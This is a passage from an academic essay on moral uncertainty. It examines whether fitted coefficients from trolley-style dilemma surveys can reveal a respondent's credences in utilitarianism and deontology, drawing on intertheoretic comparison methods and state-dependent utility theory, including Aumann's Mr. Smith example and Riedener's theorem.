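| Standard deviation of net lives | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Utilitarian share, equal range | 67% | 89% |
| Utilitarian share, equal variance | 55% | 76% |

If we read these shares as credences, we would conclude that the respondent has become much more confident in utilitarianism because of a question whose answer nobody doubted.

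Less obvious choices also change the equal-variance share. It would be 58% if each of the six numbers of net lives came up equally often, and 60% if the researcher kept the original twenty dilemmas but included the twenty "do nothing" options when calculating the standard deviations. Neither change affects the equal-range share.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss the same problem for a person choosing between options. In their example, one theory rates four options 18, 16, 6 and 0, and another rates them 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both sets of ratings have a variance of 54. If the last option is split into two options with no morally relevant difference, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory has to be scaled down relative to the first. They fix this by giving each option a size, so that dividing an option also divides its size and doesn't change the variance. A survey researcher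 could similarly give each dilemma a weight. This would remove the effect of accidental repetition, but the researcher would have to justify the weight given to, for example, a dilemma with 40 net lives.

One source of such weights would be how likely people are to face each choice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise the expected variance over all the sets of options a person might face, weighted by the prior probability of facing them. They show that rescaling within each decision can lead to a cycle, in which a person should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. MacAskill and colleagues' book, which shares two authors with that article, tentatively favours rescaling within each decision. They argue that nobody could work out the variance over all possible options, whereas a person can at least roughly survey the options in front of her. They also concede that, with this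 method, removing an option nobody would choose can change which of the remaining options is best. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that every rescaling method has this kind of dependence on irrelevant options if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one theory decide everything.

A survey's designer follows neither version. She rescales across many decisions at once, but she wrote those decisions herself, usually choosing them to make the coefficients easy to estimate. Few people ever decide whether to kill one person to save eleven, so how often such choices appear in a survey of sacrificial dilemmas is a poor guide to how often respondents expect to face them.

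### Matching ratios

Sepielli once proposed a method that doesn't depend on any measure of spread. Even theories with no common unit can agree on ratios. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* states the rule precisely. For three options x, y and z, if

(CW₁(x) − CW₁(y)) / (CW₁(y) − CW₁(z)) = (CW₂(x) − CW₂(y)) / (CW₂(y) − CW₂(z))

then the gap between x and y is the same size on both theories. The attraction is that it uses only what each theory already provides, namely the relative sizes of its gaps, and looks for a ranking that the two have in common.

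In the running example, the rule supports either of the first two rows of the table of codings, depending on the options. If the three options are no killings and ten net lives saved, one killing and five saved, and two killings and none saved, the successive gaps are 5 and 5 on the utilitarian theory and 1 and 1 on the deontological theory. The ratios match, so one violation equals five lives and the utilitarian share is 50%. If the options instead save ten, nine and eight net lives, with the same numbers of killings, the utilitarian gaps are 1 and 1. The ratios match again, but one violation now equals one life and the utilitarian share is 17%.

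MacAskill and colleagues show that the same thing happens with theories that philosophers hold. Their example compares utilitarianism with prioritarianism, on which a gain in wellbeing matters more if it goes to someone worse off. A drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each. On both theories, saving both women is exactly twice as good as saving one, so the rule equates the value of saving one woman on the two theories. Suppose the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length in years. If the women are 16, saving one is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on utilitarianism and 5 − 4 = 1 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If they are 64, saving one is still worth 9 on utilitarianism but only about 0.54 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units. According to Tarsney, Sepielli abandoned the proposal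 because of such inconsistencies.

### Shared content

Another approach looks at what the theories are about. Jacob Ross suggests finding two options whose difference in value is not in dispute between the theories and using that difference as the common unit. Tarsney develops a related idea with the example of Clara, who is certain that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does. Let p be her credence in the theory that only pleasure counts. Tarsney measures pleasure in hedons, and beauty in aesthetons, each of which is worth as much as one hedon if beauty counts at all. The expected value of an option is then

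hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons

Pleasure counts in full because both theories value it equally, and beauty is discounted by the credence that it has no value.

Most real deontologists also think that saving lives is good, so the approach fits them better than the theory in the running example, which counts only violations. Replace that theory with a moderate one, on which each net life saved counts as it does for a utilitarian and a killing is as bad as the loss of m lives. A respondent with credence C in utilitarianism then has, for an act that saves n net lives by killing one person, an expected lead of

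C × n + (1 − C) × (n − m) = n − (1 − C) × m

Dividing by the temperature gives the two coefficients, 1/τ for lives and (1 − C) × m / τ for the violation. With fitted values of 0.4 and 2.0, the temperature is 2.5 lives and (1 − C) × m = 5, so C = 1 − 5/m. Since credence cannot be negative, m must be at least 5. If the moderate theory equates a killing with 10 lives (m = 10), her credence in utilitarianism is 0.5. If it equates a killing with 50 lives (m = 50), her credence is 0.9.

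On this reading, the coefficient for lives does not depend on credence, because lives count equally whichever theory is true. A utilitarian share calculated from the two coefficients is therefore not a credence, whatever units are used. The agreement about lives settles the conversion rate between the theories, and the remaining unknown, m, is a comparison within a single theory. That is progress because a convinced moderate could say how many lives would justify a killing. But m still cannot be worked out from the answers of someone who is unsure between the theories.

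Two theories with nothing in common can sometimes be compared through a third. If Clara has some credence in a theory on which both knowledge and pleasure matter, Tarsney uses that theory's exchange rate between them to compare the theory that only knowledge matters with the theory that only pleasure does. Suppose the respondent divides her credence between the lives-only theory, the violations-only theory and a mixed theory that counts both and equates a violation with five lives. The researcher can then infer from the fitted coefficients that she has equal credence in the lives-only and violations-only theories, but not how much she has in the mixed one. Credences of 50%, 50% and 0 with a temperature of 1.25 lives give the same coefficients as credences of 10%, 10% and 80% with a temperature of 2.25 lives.

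The approach has limits that Tarsney accepts. He aims only to show that some theories are comparable. Clara's theories might also rest on different accounts of what value is, and then their agreement that pleasure is valuable would not show that they value it to the same degree. It can also be unclear which part is shared. MacAskill and colleagues describe Ursula, who believed that wrong acts are ten times as wrong as wrong omissions and now believes that they are equally wrong. Either she has come to think omissions worse than she did, or she has come to think acts less bad. If she is unsure between the old view and the new one, the conversion rate between them depends on which change it was, and the ranking of options on the new view is the same in both cases. (Ross has also suggested working backwards to the rate from judgments about which hedges would be reasonable.)

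### Priors, penalties and shared temperatures

A researcher who never calculates a share may still have compared the theories while fitting the model. With few answers per person, researchers often add a ridge penalty, a term that grows with the square of each coefficient and so keeps the estimates small. The penalty is equivalent to a prior in which each coefficient comes from a normal distribution centred on zero. A researcher who applies the same penalty to both coefficients assumes, before seeing any answers, that one unit of lives and one unit of violations typically have effects of the same size. Unless she expects people to favour one theory over the other, this amounts to assuming that the two conversion rates are about equal for the units she chose.

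Without a penalty, the choice of units does not affect the predictions. To see how a penalty changes this, suppose the respondent answers each of the original twenty dilemmas once, and replace each answer with its probability under the coefficients 0.4 and 2.0, so that chance does not affect the results. The penalty is half the sum of the squared coefficients, which corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 1. The table shows all coefficients converted back to single lives and whole violations.

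| Penalty applied to | Per net life | Per violation | Net lives per violation | Probability of killing, 4 net lives | Probability of killing, 9 net lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.40 | 2.00 | 5.0 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Lives counted singly | 0.28 | 0.95 | 3.4 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Lives counted in fives | 0.21 | 0.73 | 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Variables divided by standard deviation | 0.29 | 1.30 | 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.79 |

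Counting lives in fives now changes the predicted choices. It multiplies the coefficient for lives by five, so the penalty on that coefficient is 25 times as large and the estimate shrinks further. In every row the coefficient for violations shrinks by a larger fraction than the one for lives, which lowers the exchange rate. In two rows the model predicts that the respondent will usually kill when four net lives are at stake, although she usually refuses.

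Dividing by the standard deviations first, as the study of fair sequential decisions did with its Moral Machine data, limits the distortion here. But it also builds the equal-variance comparison into the fit, and that comparison depends on the choice of dilemmas. The distortion shrinks as answers accumulate. With 100 answers to each of the twenty dilemmas, the exchange rate would be at least 4.97 in every row, but a typical Moral Machine respondent gives only 13 answers.

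In a mixture model, a shared temperature can introduce the hidden comparison between theories. In the earlier mixture, 30%, 41.6% and 55% of answers favoured killing at 0, 5 and 50 net lives. The utilitarian temperature was five lives, and the deontological answers favoured killing 10% of the time, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.455 violations. If a researcher counts lives singly and gives both theories the same temperature, she can't reproduce the three rates, whatever proportion of answers she treats as utilitarian. The temperature has to be below about 1.2 to get 30% at zero net lives, and the predicted rates at 5 and 50 lives then differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point, while the observed rates differ by 13 points.

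If she counted lives in units of eleven, the same model would fit perfectly, because five lives is 0.455 of a unit. She might take this as evidence that one violation is as serious as the loss of eleven lives. That inference holds only if people's answers are equally noisy whichever theory they follow, but someone who looks up a rule may well answer more consistently than someone who estimates deaths.

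## Separating belief from value in decision theory

Suppose the respondent in the running example answered without any noise. She kills one person whenever that saves more than five net lives, refuses whenever it saves fewer, and gives the same answers every day. However many questions a researcher asks, the only thing he can learn about her is that threshold. Indifference at five net lives means that

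C × 5 = (1 − C) × k

where C is her credence in utilitarianism and k is the number of lives to which one violation converts. A credence of 0.5 fits if k is 5, and a credence of 0.9 fits if k is 45. Perfect consistency takes the temperature off the list of unknowns, but it also takes away the steepness of her answers, so one unknown stays free, as it did before.

Decision theorists know this problem from ordinary uncertainty, where people are unsure about facts instead of moral theories.

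### Bets on an operation

The usual way to infer a person's beliefs from her behaviour is to look at her bets. If she would rather win $50 if it rains tomorrow than $50 if it stays dry, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose preferences among bets satisfy certain conditions acts as though she maximised expected utility, with a definite probability for every event. Expected utility is the sum, over all possible states of the world, of the probability of each state multiplied by the utility of what she gets in it.

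In a letter to Savage, Robert Aumann described a case in which this method fails. It concerns a man whom Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, calls Mr. Smith. His wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her, and because he is a surgeon, she wants to know what he thinks of her chances. She has a decision theorist offer him bets on the outcome.

In one version of the story, Mr. Smith thinks his wife's operation is equally likely to succeed or fail, but if she died he would enjoy everything, including money, half as much. He is therefore indifferent between winning $50 if the operation succeeds and winning $100 if it fails. A decision theorist who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to him either way will conclude that he puts the probability of success at two thirds.

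| Probability of success | Value of a dollar after failure, relative to success | Worth of $50 if it succeeds | Worth of $100 if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 45 | 45 |

The man in the last row is nearly sure that his wife will live, but would badly need the money if she died. The three men would accept and refuse the same bets, at any stakes, because their choices depend only on the product of a state's probability and the value of a dollar in that state.

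In the moral case, the state of the world is which theory is true, the probability is the credence and the relative value of a dollar is the conversion rate. Killing one person to save ten is then a bet that results in a net gain of nine lives if utilitarianism is true and in one violation if deontology is true. The moral case is harder in one respect, because a theory that counts only lives and one that counts only violations share no unit whose value could be assumed to stay the same. A dollar is the same thing whether or not the operation succeeds, so that assumption is at least defensible for money.

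### What counts as a constant outcome

Even where two states share an outcome, the inferred probabilities depend on which shared outcome is assumed to have the same value in both. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Jay Kadane made this point in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), and an example with two currencies illustrates it. Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 or 150 yen tomorrow, and a woman is indifferent between winning a dollar if it buys 100 yen and winning a dollar if it buys 150. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks them equally likely. But she is also indifferent between winning 100 yen in the first case and 150 yen in the second, since each is worth a dollar. If a yen is worth the same to her in both cases, she gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. Both descriptions fit all her preferences, so Savage's probabilities are unique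 only once someone has decided which prizes have the same value in every state.

Two moderate moral theories can play the part of the two exchange rates. Both count lives and violations, but one holds that a killing is as bad as the loss of two lives, and the other that it is as bad as the loss of ten. A person divides her credence between them and is indifferent about killing one person when five net lives are at stake. If a life has the same value on both theories, her credence C in the more permissive one satisfies

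C × (5 − 2) + (1 − C) × (5 − 10) = 0

which gives 0.625. If instead a killing is equally bad on both theories, a life is worth half a killing on the permissive theory and a tenth of a killing on the strict one. The equation becomes

C × (5/2 − 1) + (1 − C) × (5/10 − 1) = 0

and her credence is 0.25. So she either leans towards the permissive theory or finds the strict one three times as likely, depending on whether she thinks the two theories disagree about how bad killing is or about how good it is to save a life.

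Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, work within Savage's framework but let the utility of an outcome depend on the event, so the probabilities are no longer unique. They then give an economic reason for choosing one distribution as the person's "subjective probabilities". A researcher who turns coefficients into shares also chooses one answer among many, usually without giving a reason.

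### What Mr. Smith's bets reveal

Baccelli considers four ways Mr. Smith might react to his wife's death. The probability of success is known in each case, so we can compare it with the probability we would infer from his bets.

| If his wife died, he would | Utility of x dollars after failure | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| become more cautious | √x | Which event he thinks likelier changes with the stakes |
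| give up worldly goods | −x | An impossible event is likelier than failure |
| stop caring about anything | constant | The operation is certain to succeed |
| enjoy everything half as much | x/2 | Success is twice as likely as failure |

Which event the cautious man bets on depends on how much money is at stake. Suppose the operation is equally likely to succeed or fail, and he can bet either on failure or on an event that has a probability of 0.1 and can happen only if the operation succeeds. With $100 at stake, the bet on the unlikely event is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the bet on failure is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he bets on the unlikely event. With $9 at stake, the bets are worth 0.9 and 1.5, so he bets on failure. These choices break one of Savage's conditions, so a careful observer would notice that something was wrong. The ascetic's choices break a different condition.

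The other two men's bets satisfy all of Savage's conditions, and the observer could not tell from them that anything was wrong. The man who would enjoy everything half as much corresponds to a respondent whose theories have unequal conversion rates. The man who would stop caring corresponds to someone with some credence in nihilism, the view that no option is morally better than any other. Suppose a respondent has credences of 0.2 in utilitarianism, 0.2 in deontology and 0.6 in nihilism, and a violation converts to five lives. She is indifferent at five net lives, as is someone with credences of 0.5 in utilitarianism, 0.5 in deontology and none in nihilism, so her choices would never show that she thinks nihilism is the most likely view.

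Baccelli concludes that a bettor's choices support only one inference about his beliefs. If he cares what happens if the operation fails, he must think it could fail. Baccelli also considers Savage's reply, which was to describe the prizes more fully, so that "$50 and the operation has failed" and "$50 and the operation has succeeded" become different outcomes. This requires the bettor to have preferences about impossible bets, such as one that pays "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Others give up on probabilities and estimate only the products of probability and value, which are enough to predict behaviour but not to learn a surgeon's opinion or a respondent's credences.

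### Working back from judgments about hedging

Moral philosophers have also tried to use this equation to find the conversion rate instead of the probability. Tarsney describes a 2006 proposal by Jacob Ross. We often have a view about what someone unsure between two theories could reasonably do, and Ross suggests working backwards from that view to the comparison between the theories that would support it. Suppose it seems right that a person with equal credence in utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing should kill one person only if the net saving is at least seven lives. Then one violation of the ban converts to seven lives. If the same judgment were about a person 80% confident in utilitarianism, one violation would convert to 28 lives. We therefore need to know the credences to calculate the rate.

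Tarsney objects that our judgments about what is reasonable in such cases may not be reliable, and that even if they are, the method doesn't explain the rates it produces. For example, it doesn't explain why the threshold should be seven rather than six or twelve. Critics of hedging doubt that any such explanation is possible, so Tarsney thinks the method leaves a large part of the problem unsolved.

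His objection about explanation matters a good deal if the question is how the theories really compare. A psychologist who wants to know which rate a respondent uses doesn't need an explanation of it, since a respondent may use a rate of seven for no good reason. She does need to know the credences, but Ross's method can supply them if she describes a case in which they are given. She could ask how many lives would have to be at stake before Anna, who is equally confident in both theories, should kill. The answer would be the conversion rate that the respondent thinks right for Anna, which is probably close to the one the respondent uses.

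### Riedener's theorem

Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, uses a method of this kind to prove a theorem. He points out that a theory can weigh heavily in someone's judgments because she thinks it is probable, or because she thinks it is improbable but that a great deal is at stake if it is true, and he asks what the difference consists in. He considers only axiologies, which are theories about which outcomes are better than others, so a deontological theory fits only if we recast it as the view that violations of duty make outcomes worse.

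His answer relies on three kinds of judgment:

- Which prospects are better according to each theory, where a prospect may involve chances of different outcomes.
- Which prospects would be better overall if the theories had certain stated probabilities of being true.
- Which prospects are better overall in the light of the person's own uncertainty, where what happens may depend on which theory is true.

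An example of his shows what each kind contributes. On one theory, the welfare of animals and humans matters equally, and on the other, animal welfare matters half as much. You can tell the theories apart by asking whether the certain death of a bear called Bruin would be as bad as the certain death of a human called Maria, or only as bad as an even chance of it. (Riedener assumes that dying would be equally bad for both of them.)

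Suppose the theories were equally likely to be true, and compare two prospects. In one, Maria dies if the first theory is true, and in the other, she dies if the second is true. If you find these equally bad, you take a human life to have the same value on both theories, which fixes the conversion rate between them.

The final step uses your own uncertainty about which theory is true. If you judged earlier that a human life is worth the same on both theories, and you now find it as bad for two people to die if the first theory is true as for one person to die if the second is true, you find the first theory half as likely as the second. Your credences are then 1/3 and 2/3. If you had judged earlier that a human life was worth twice as much on the second theory, the same final judgment would have given credences of 1/2 and 1/2.

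Riedener uses the credences of 1/3 and 2/3 to decide whether to become a vegan, assuming this would benefit animals by some amount and make humans worse off by 60% of that amount. Veganism scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on the first theory and 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 on the second. Its expected value is 0.4/3 − 0.2/3, or about 0.07, so becoming a vegan is better in expectation even though it is worse on the likelier theory.

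The theorem gives conditions that guarantee that this procedure works. Each set of judgments has to satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, including completeness, which requires a verdict on every pair of prospects. The judgments about stated probabilities have to respect agreement between the theories, so that if all the theories find two prospects equally good, they are equally good overall. No theory may rank all prospects as equal, which excludes nihilism. Finally, a consistency condition links the person's judgments under her own uncertainty to her judgments about stated probabilities, so that only the probabilities change between the two. If two prospects differ only in what happens if one particular theory is true, and she prefers one of them given her own uncertainty, she must also prefer it when the theories have any stated probabilities above zero. The reverse must also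 hold, except for theories she has ruled out. Under these conditions, exactly one set of credences and one scale of value across the theories, apart from its zero and unit, fit all her judgments.

Riedener also proves that without the judgments about stated probabilities, each theory gets a single value function that already contains its probability, so the theory's probability and value cannot be separated. A set of noise-free answers to moral dilemmas would give a researcher these combined functions.

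### The assumption that theories are comparable

Sceptics about comparisons between theories can object that the theorem assumes what they deny. Completeness requires a person to judge whether a killing if one theory is true is worse than the loss of 5, 6 or 600 lives if the other is true. Edward Gracely thinks that such comparisons are "essentially meaningless", and John Broome believes that for most pairs of theories there is no sensible average to take. Someone who agrees with them should leave these questions unanswered, so the theorem would not apply to her.

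Riedener concedes that completeness is too strong. He doubts, for example, that there is an exact number of hangnails that is as bad, on a theory that counts only pleasure and pain, as breaking a particular promise is on a roughly deontological theory. But he argues that it is hard to deny all such comparisons. Someone evenly divided between the two theories in the running example may find it obvious that she should kill one person to save a million and obvious that she should not do so for a net gain of one life. Given the other axioms, she has then accepted that a violation on one theory is worse than the loss of one life on the other, but less bad than the loss of a million. Riedener later drops completeness and represents a person by a set of value scales, on which a comparison holds if it holds on every scale in the set.

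With a set of scales, however, credences become harder to recover. Suppose the respondent would refuse to kill for fewer than three net lives, would kill for more than ten, and has no view about the numbers in between. That fits a credence of 0.5 and a conversion rate somewhere between three and ten lives. It fits equally well with a conversion rate of exactly five and a credence somewhere between 0.33 and 0.63. Riedener thinks such imprecise credences can be reasonable, but he sets them aside because the problem they raise is not specific to uncertainty about axiologies. A survey that makes people choose would miss the gap between three and ten, since a forced answer looks the same whether or not the respondent has a view.

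It is also unclear whether people have the judgments the theorem needs. Brian Hedden reports having few if any intuitions about which prospects are better under moral uncertainty. Riedener thinks most people could judge many cases if pressed, for instance that an equal distribution of welfare is better than a grossly unequal one with a marginally larger total. He admits that people rarely satisfy all his conditions, and that his definition of credence may therefore be of little use for describing them. His theory is about which judgments would be correct, so a psychologist who used it would have to find out how far real respondents depart from the conditions.

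### Dilemmas with stated probabilities

To separate credence from conversion rate in the running example, a study would need two sets of answers from each respondent. The first set, from ordinary dilemmas, gives her exchange rate of five net lives per violation. The second comes from the same dilemmas with the probabilities of the theories supplied. Riedener suggests imagining that God chose which theory is true using an unpredictable quantum device, so that the probabilities are a physical fact about the device.

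Suppose killing one person would save 21, a net gain of 20 lives. If utilitarianism has a stated probability x, the respondent is indifferent when x × 20 = (1 − x) × k. The three respondents whose ordinary answers were indistinguishable now differ widely.

| Credence in utilitarianism | Lives per violation | Stated probability of utilitarianism at which she is indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.20 |
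| 0.9 | 45 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

The researcher reads k from these answers and then solves C / (1 − C) = k / 5 for the credence C. Both steps use only points of indifference, so it does not matter if people answer the stranger questions more noisily.

Economists have results of this kind for bets. In *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, Wakker (1987) reports that Karni, Schmeidler and Vind showed that one can recover a person's probabilities uniquely if one also knows her preferences given a hypothetical probability distribution over the states. Their outcomes are lotteries over prizes, and Wakker adapts the result to outcomes that vary continuously, as amounts of money do. Lives come in whole numbers, so a moral study would be closer to the original version and would need to offer chances of saving people.

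Baccelli, however, reports a proof that preferences given hypothetical probabilities are not enough when both options in each comparison share the same probabilities. The two claims are compatible if the recovery depends on the person taking the stated probabilities at face value. Suppose the respondent with a credence of 0.5 always halves the stated odds of utilitarianism because she can't quite believe them. Told that the theories are equally likely, she gives utilitarianism a probability of one third and is indifferent at ten net lives. The researcher infers that a violation converts to ten lives and that her credence in utilitarianism is 0.67. Varying the stated probability would not expose the mistake, because always halving the odds affects her answers in the same way as doubling the conversion rate. It would expose someone who ignored the stated probabilities, since her answers would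 not change with them.

To close this gap, the person has to compare options across different probabilities. In another theorem by Karni and Schmeidler, which Baccelli presents in detail, Mr. Smith ranks outcomes such as "$100 and the operation has succeeded" and "$0 and the operation has failed", along with lotteries over such outcomes. The probability of success is specified in each lottery, so his own opinion of his wife's chances does not affect his ranking. Riedener's second kind of judgment has the same structure. In a moral study, participants would judge whether it is worse that someone kills in a world where deontology is true or that five people die in a world where utilitarianism is true.

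Baccelli calls these "impossible choices". Nobody chooses whether his wife survived or died, and people act only on the beliefs they have, so they never choose between options across two conflicting sets of beliefs. He argues that any complete solution has to accept such preferences when the person has no influence over the event, and that economists who want to identify beliefs must therefore look beyond choices. This is a problem for economists, who like to infer preferences from behaviour. It is much less of a problem for moral psychologists, because answers to trolley problems are already reports about situations the respondents will never face. Their greater worry is whether respondents understand the question.

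### Asking for the credence

Asking people how likely they think each theory is would be simpler and would avoid strange hypothetical questions. If someone reports a credence of 0.5 and has an exchange rate of five, the conversion rate is five lives. A study would have to describe the theories in terms that people without philosophical training can follow. It should also include an option for "none of these" or "nothing is right or wrong", because a nihilist's choices would not show that she is one.

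Economists are wary of such reports because people may not act on the beliefs they state. Riedener similarly worries that someone might report no confidence in a theory that values only human welfare, yet give it considerable weight whenever she judges what is best. He thinks she has some credence in the theory and has misjudged her own confidence. He also thinks that putting numbers on theories by introspection soon feels arbitrary.

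Small errors in a reported credence matter a great deal near 0 or 1. With an exchange rate of five, a reported credence of 0.9 implies a conversion rate of 45 lives per violation, and 0.95 implies 95. But reported credences can be checked against judgments about dilemmas. At that exchange rate, someone who reports a credence of 0.9 should be indifferent at a stated probability of 0.69 in the dilemma with 20 net lives. If she is indifferent at 0.2 instead, her report is inconsistent with her judgments. Riedener would go by the judgments, since he defines credence as the weight a theory receives in them. A researcher without that definition would have to say whether she meant to measure the reported credence or the weight implied by the judgments.

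### Influencing the state

Jacques Drèze proposed a way to infer the beliefs of people who can affect the outcome. His example is an archer betting on whether he will hit a target. If the archer is offered $100 for a miss, he can miss on purpose, so his bets are a poor guide to how good he thinks he is. With a model that includes his ability to change the odds, we can infer from his behaviour how much he cares about hitting and missing and how likely he thinks each is. Baccelli objects that this doesn't help with people like Mr. Smith, who cannot influence the operation.

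No one can make utilitarianism more likely to be true, so with respect to moral theories everyone is in Mr. Smith's position. At most, a person can affect the facts on which a theory's verdict depends, for example by asking the one person on the track for his consent. How hard she tries would depend on both her credence in the theory and how much she minds violating the rule, so it would again reveal only their product.

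A researcher might instead try to change the respondent's beliefs, by giving her a good argument for utilitarianism, and see how her answers change. If her threshold falls from 5 net lives to 2.5 and the conversion rate has not changed, her odds on utilitarianism have doubled. Her credence could have risen from 0.5 to 0.67, from 0.9 to 0.95 or from 0.1 to 0.18. Such an experiment could measure how persuasive an argument is, but not how confident anyone was before or after hearing it.

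### Rules that are not linear in probability

The discussion so far assumes that a theory's influence is proportional to a person's credence in it. But people who are cautious about moral risk may give extra weight to whichever theory assigns an option the lower value. To do this, they must compare levels of value between theories, and this comparison can show in their choices.

Describe each option by the number of people who die and the number of killings it involves. Let U be its utilitarian value, which is minus the number of deaths, and let D be its deontological value, which is minus k for each killing. A simple cautious rule, which is a special case of what economists call rank-dependent utility, is

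value = C × U + (1 − C) × D − λ × C × (1 − C) × |U − D|

where |U − D| is the size of the gap between the two theories' verdicts, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how cautious she is. If λ is 0, this is expected choiceworthiness.

Let the credence C be 0.5, the conversion rate k be five deaths per killing, and λ be 0.5. Among options with fewer than five deaths per killing, the deontological theory assigns the lower value and receives a weight of 0.625, so one more killing is as bad as 8.3 more deaths. Among options with more than five deaths per killing, the utilitarian theory assigns the lower value and receives the larger weight, so one more killing is only as bad as three more deaths. The exchange rate therefore changes at the conversion rate. A respondent with the same λ, a credence of 0.9 and a conversion rate of 45 has similar exchange rates, 7.6 and 2.6, but hers change at 45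 deaths per killing. Once researchers have found the conversion rate, they can use the two exchange rates to calculate the weight of the utilitarian theory on either side of it. For the first respondent these weights are 0.375 and 0.625, and her credence is their average, 0.5.

This repair needs only ordinary dilemmas, without hypothetical probabilities or reports. But the survey would have to cover a wide range of deaths per killing and compare options that lie on the same side of the change, which few sacrificial dilemmas do. Response noise would blur the change, so finding it would take many answers. Averaging the two weights is also correct only for this rule. If the researcher assumes only that the respondent always overweights the theory that rates an option lower, the most she can conclude is that the credence lies between 0.375 and 0.625.

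The exchange rate might also change for reasons unrelated to moral risk. A respondent might feel that the first killing matters far more than the second, or stop paying attention to deaths beyond a certain number. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, her exchange rate is the same everywhere, so the method has no change to use.

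## What a fitted weight could stand for

The methods for recovering a credence assume that the respondent has credences in several theories and that all of them influence each decision. But a person could pick one theory and stick to it, or follow different theories on different occasions. She could also have no doubts about morality and care about more than one thing. A fitted weight means something different in each case.

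### Four people and three dilemmas

Suppose four people face three dilemmas many times. In all three, killing a person breaks a rule but saves lives: a net 2 in one dilemma, 5 in another and 50 in the third. Eve, Fay and Maya each have a credence of 0.6 in the utilitarian theory, which counts only lives, and 0.4 in the deontological theory, which counts only rule violations. Petra believes neither theory.

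- Eve maximises expected choiceworthiness. For her, one violation converts to 7.5 lives, and her temperature is 1.5 lives.
- Petra is certain of a pluralist theory, meaning one on which several things matter in their own right. On her theory, one violation is as bad as the loss of five lives. Her temperature is 2.5 lives.
- Fay follows the theory she finds likeliest, which is utilitarianism, but gives the opposite answer by mistake 5% of the time.
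- Maya follows each theory as often as she believes it, so 60% of her answers follow utilitarianism and 40% follow deontology. She also slips 5% of the time.

| Probability of choosing to kill | 2 net lives | 5 net lives | 50 net lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 23% | 50% | 100% |
| Petra | 23% | 50% | 100% |
| Fay | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Maya | 59% | 59% | 59% |

Eve and Petra give the same answers because the same formula describes both. When n net lives are at stake, Eve's lead for killing is 0.6 × n − 0.4 × 7.5, and dividing by 1.5 gives 0.4 × n − 2.0. Petra's lead is n − 5, and dividing by 2.5 gives the same expression. Its coefficients are those of the running example, and no further choice between lives and violations will distinguish them.

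Dilemmas with stated probabilities can reveal Eve's credence, but they would give the wrong result for Petra, who can answer them even though she believes neither theory. Suppose she thinks that someone evenly divided between utilitarianism and deontology should kill once five net lives are at stake. The researcher will infer that a violation converts to five lives, and then that Petra has a credence of 0.5 in utilitarianism, a theory she is sure is false. The method works only if the researcher's list of theories includes the one she holds.

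Fay's answers would be the same whether her credence in utilitarianism were 0.51 or 0.99. A researcher could conclude from them only that it is at least 0.5, and could not detect the 0.4 that she gives to deontology. If the list had five theories, her credence in her favourite could be barely more than 0.2.

Maya is the only one whose mixing proportion equals her credence. To find that proportion, the researcher needs her rate of slips, which he can get from a dilemma where killing someone would save nobody. Both theories oppose that killing, but Maya chooses it 5% of the time. Her mixing proportion is then (0.59 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.6. But her answers don't show why the proportion is 0.6. Someone 90% confident in utilitarianism who followed the rule against killing whenever she was in a cautious mood would give the same answers if she was in that mood 40% of the time.

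It is also unclear why anyone would behave like Maya. Some philosophers find it appealing to let each theory control a share of a person's resources equal to her credence in it, which makes some sense for dividing a donations budget but less for a trolley case. If Maya thinks that killing is the better choice on balance, refusing in 40% of identical cases gains her nothing.

A weighted-sum model fitted to Maya's three rates would give lives a coefficient of zero and count each violation *in favour* of an option, by 0.36. For Fay the figure would be 2.94. Neither woman likes breaking rules, but the model can reproduce a rate of killing that is above one half and does not depend on the stakes only by giving violations a positive coefficient. It is therefore worth checking whether answers change with the stakes before interpreting any coefficient.

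### Credences on a common scale

A researcher could say that Eve has an "effective credence" of 0.5 in utilitarianism at a rate of five lives per violation, meaning that she answers exactly like a person who has that credence and uses that rate. This is a good summary of her answers as long as the researcher also reports the rate, and it fits Petra just as well.

Reading a fitted weight as a credence is more plausible when the person's moral hypotheses share a unit of value from the start. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi 2022) gives the example of Inti, who is deciding whether to eat a fish. She feels that animal suffering is negligible next to human concerns, but she suspects that this feeling is a prejudice. If the feeling is right, eating the fish has a value of 1 and avoiding it has a value of −1, because she would be disappointed. If the feeling is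 wrong, avoiding the fish is still worth −1, but eating it is worth −6. With equal credence in both, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding has −1, so she doesn't eat the fish.

Inti's two hypotheses are comparable because she built both herself, using her own disappointment as a fixed point. This makes her choices informative about her credences. Eating would be better only if her credence in the first hypothesis were above 5/7 (about 0.71). An observer who knew her four numbers could infer from her refusal that her credence was lower, and could narrow it further by offering her more and less appealing fish. But the observer would have to learn the four numbers by talking to her.

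Aboodi contrasts her with a man who finds one value function on Peter Singer's blog and another in an old manuscript by W. D. Ross, and is unsure which philosopher to trust. Nothing suggests that the two functions use the same unit, so he could not justify averaging them. A researcher who scores dilemmas separately by textbook versions of utilitarianism and deontology is in much the same position.

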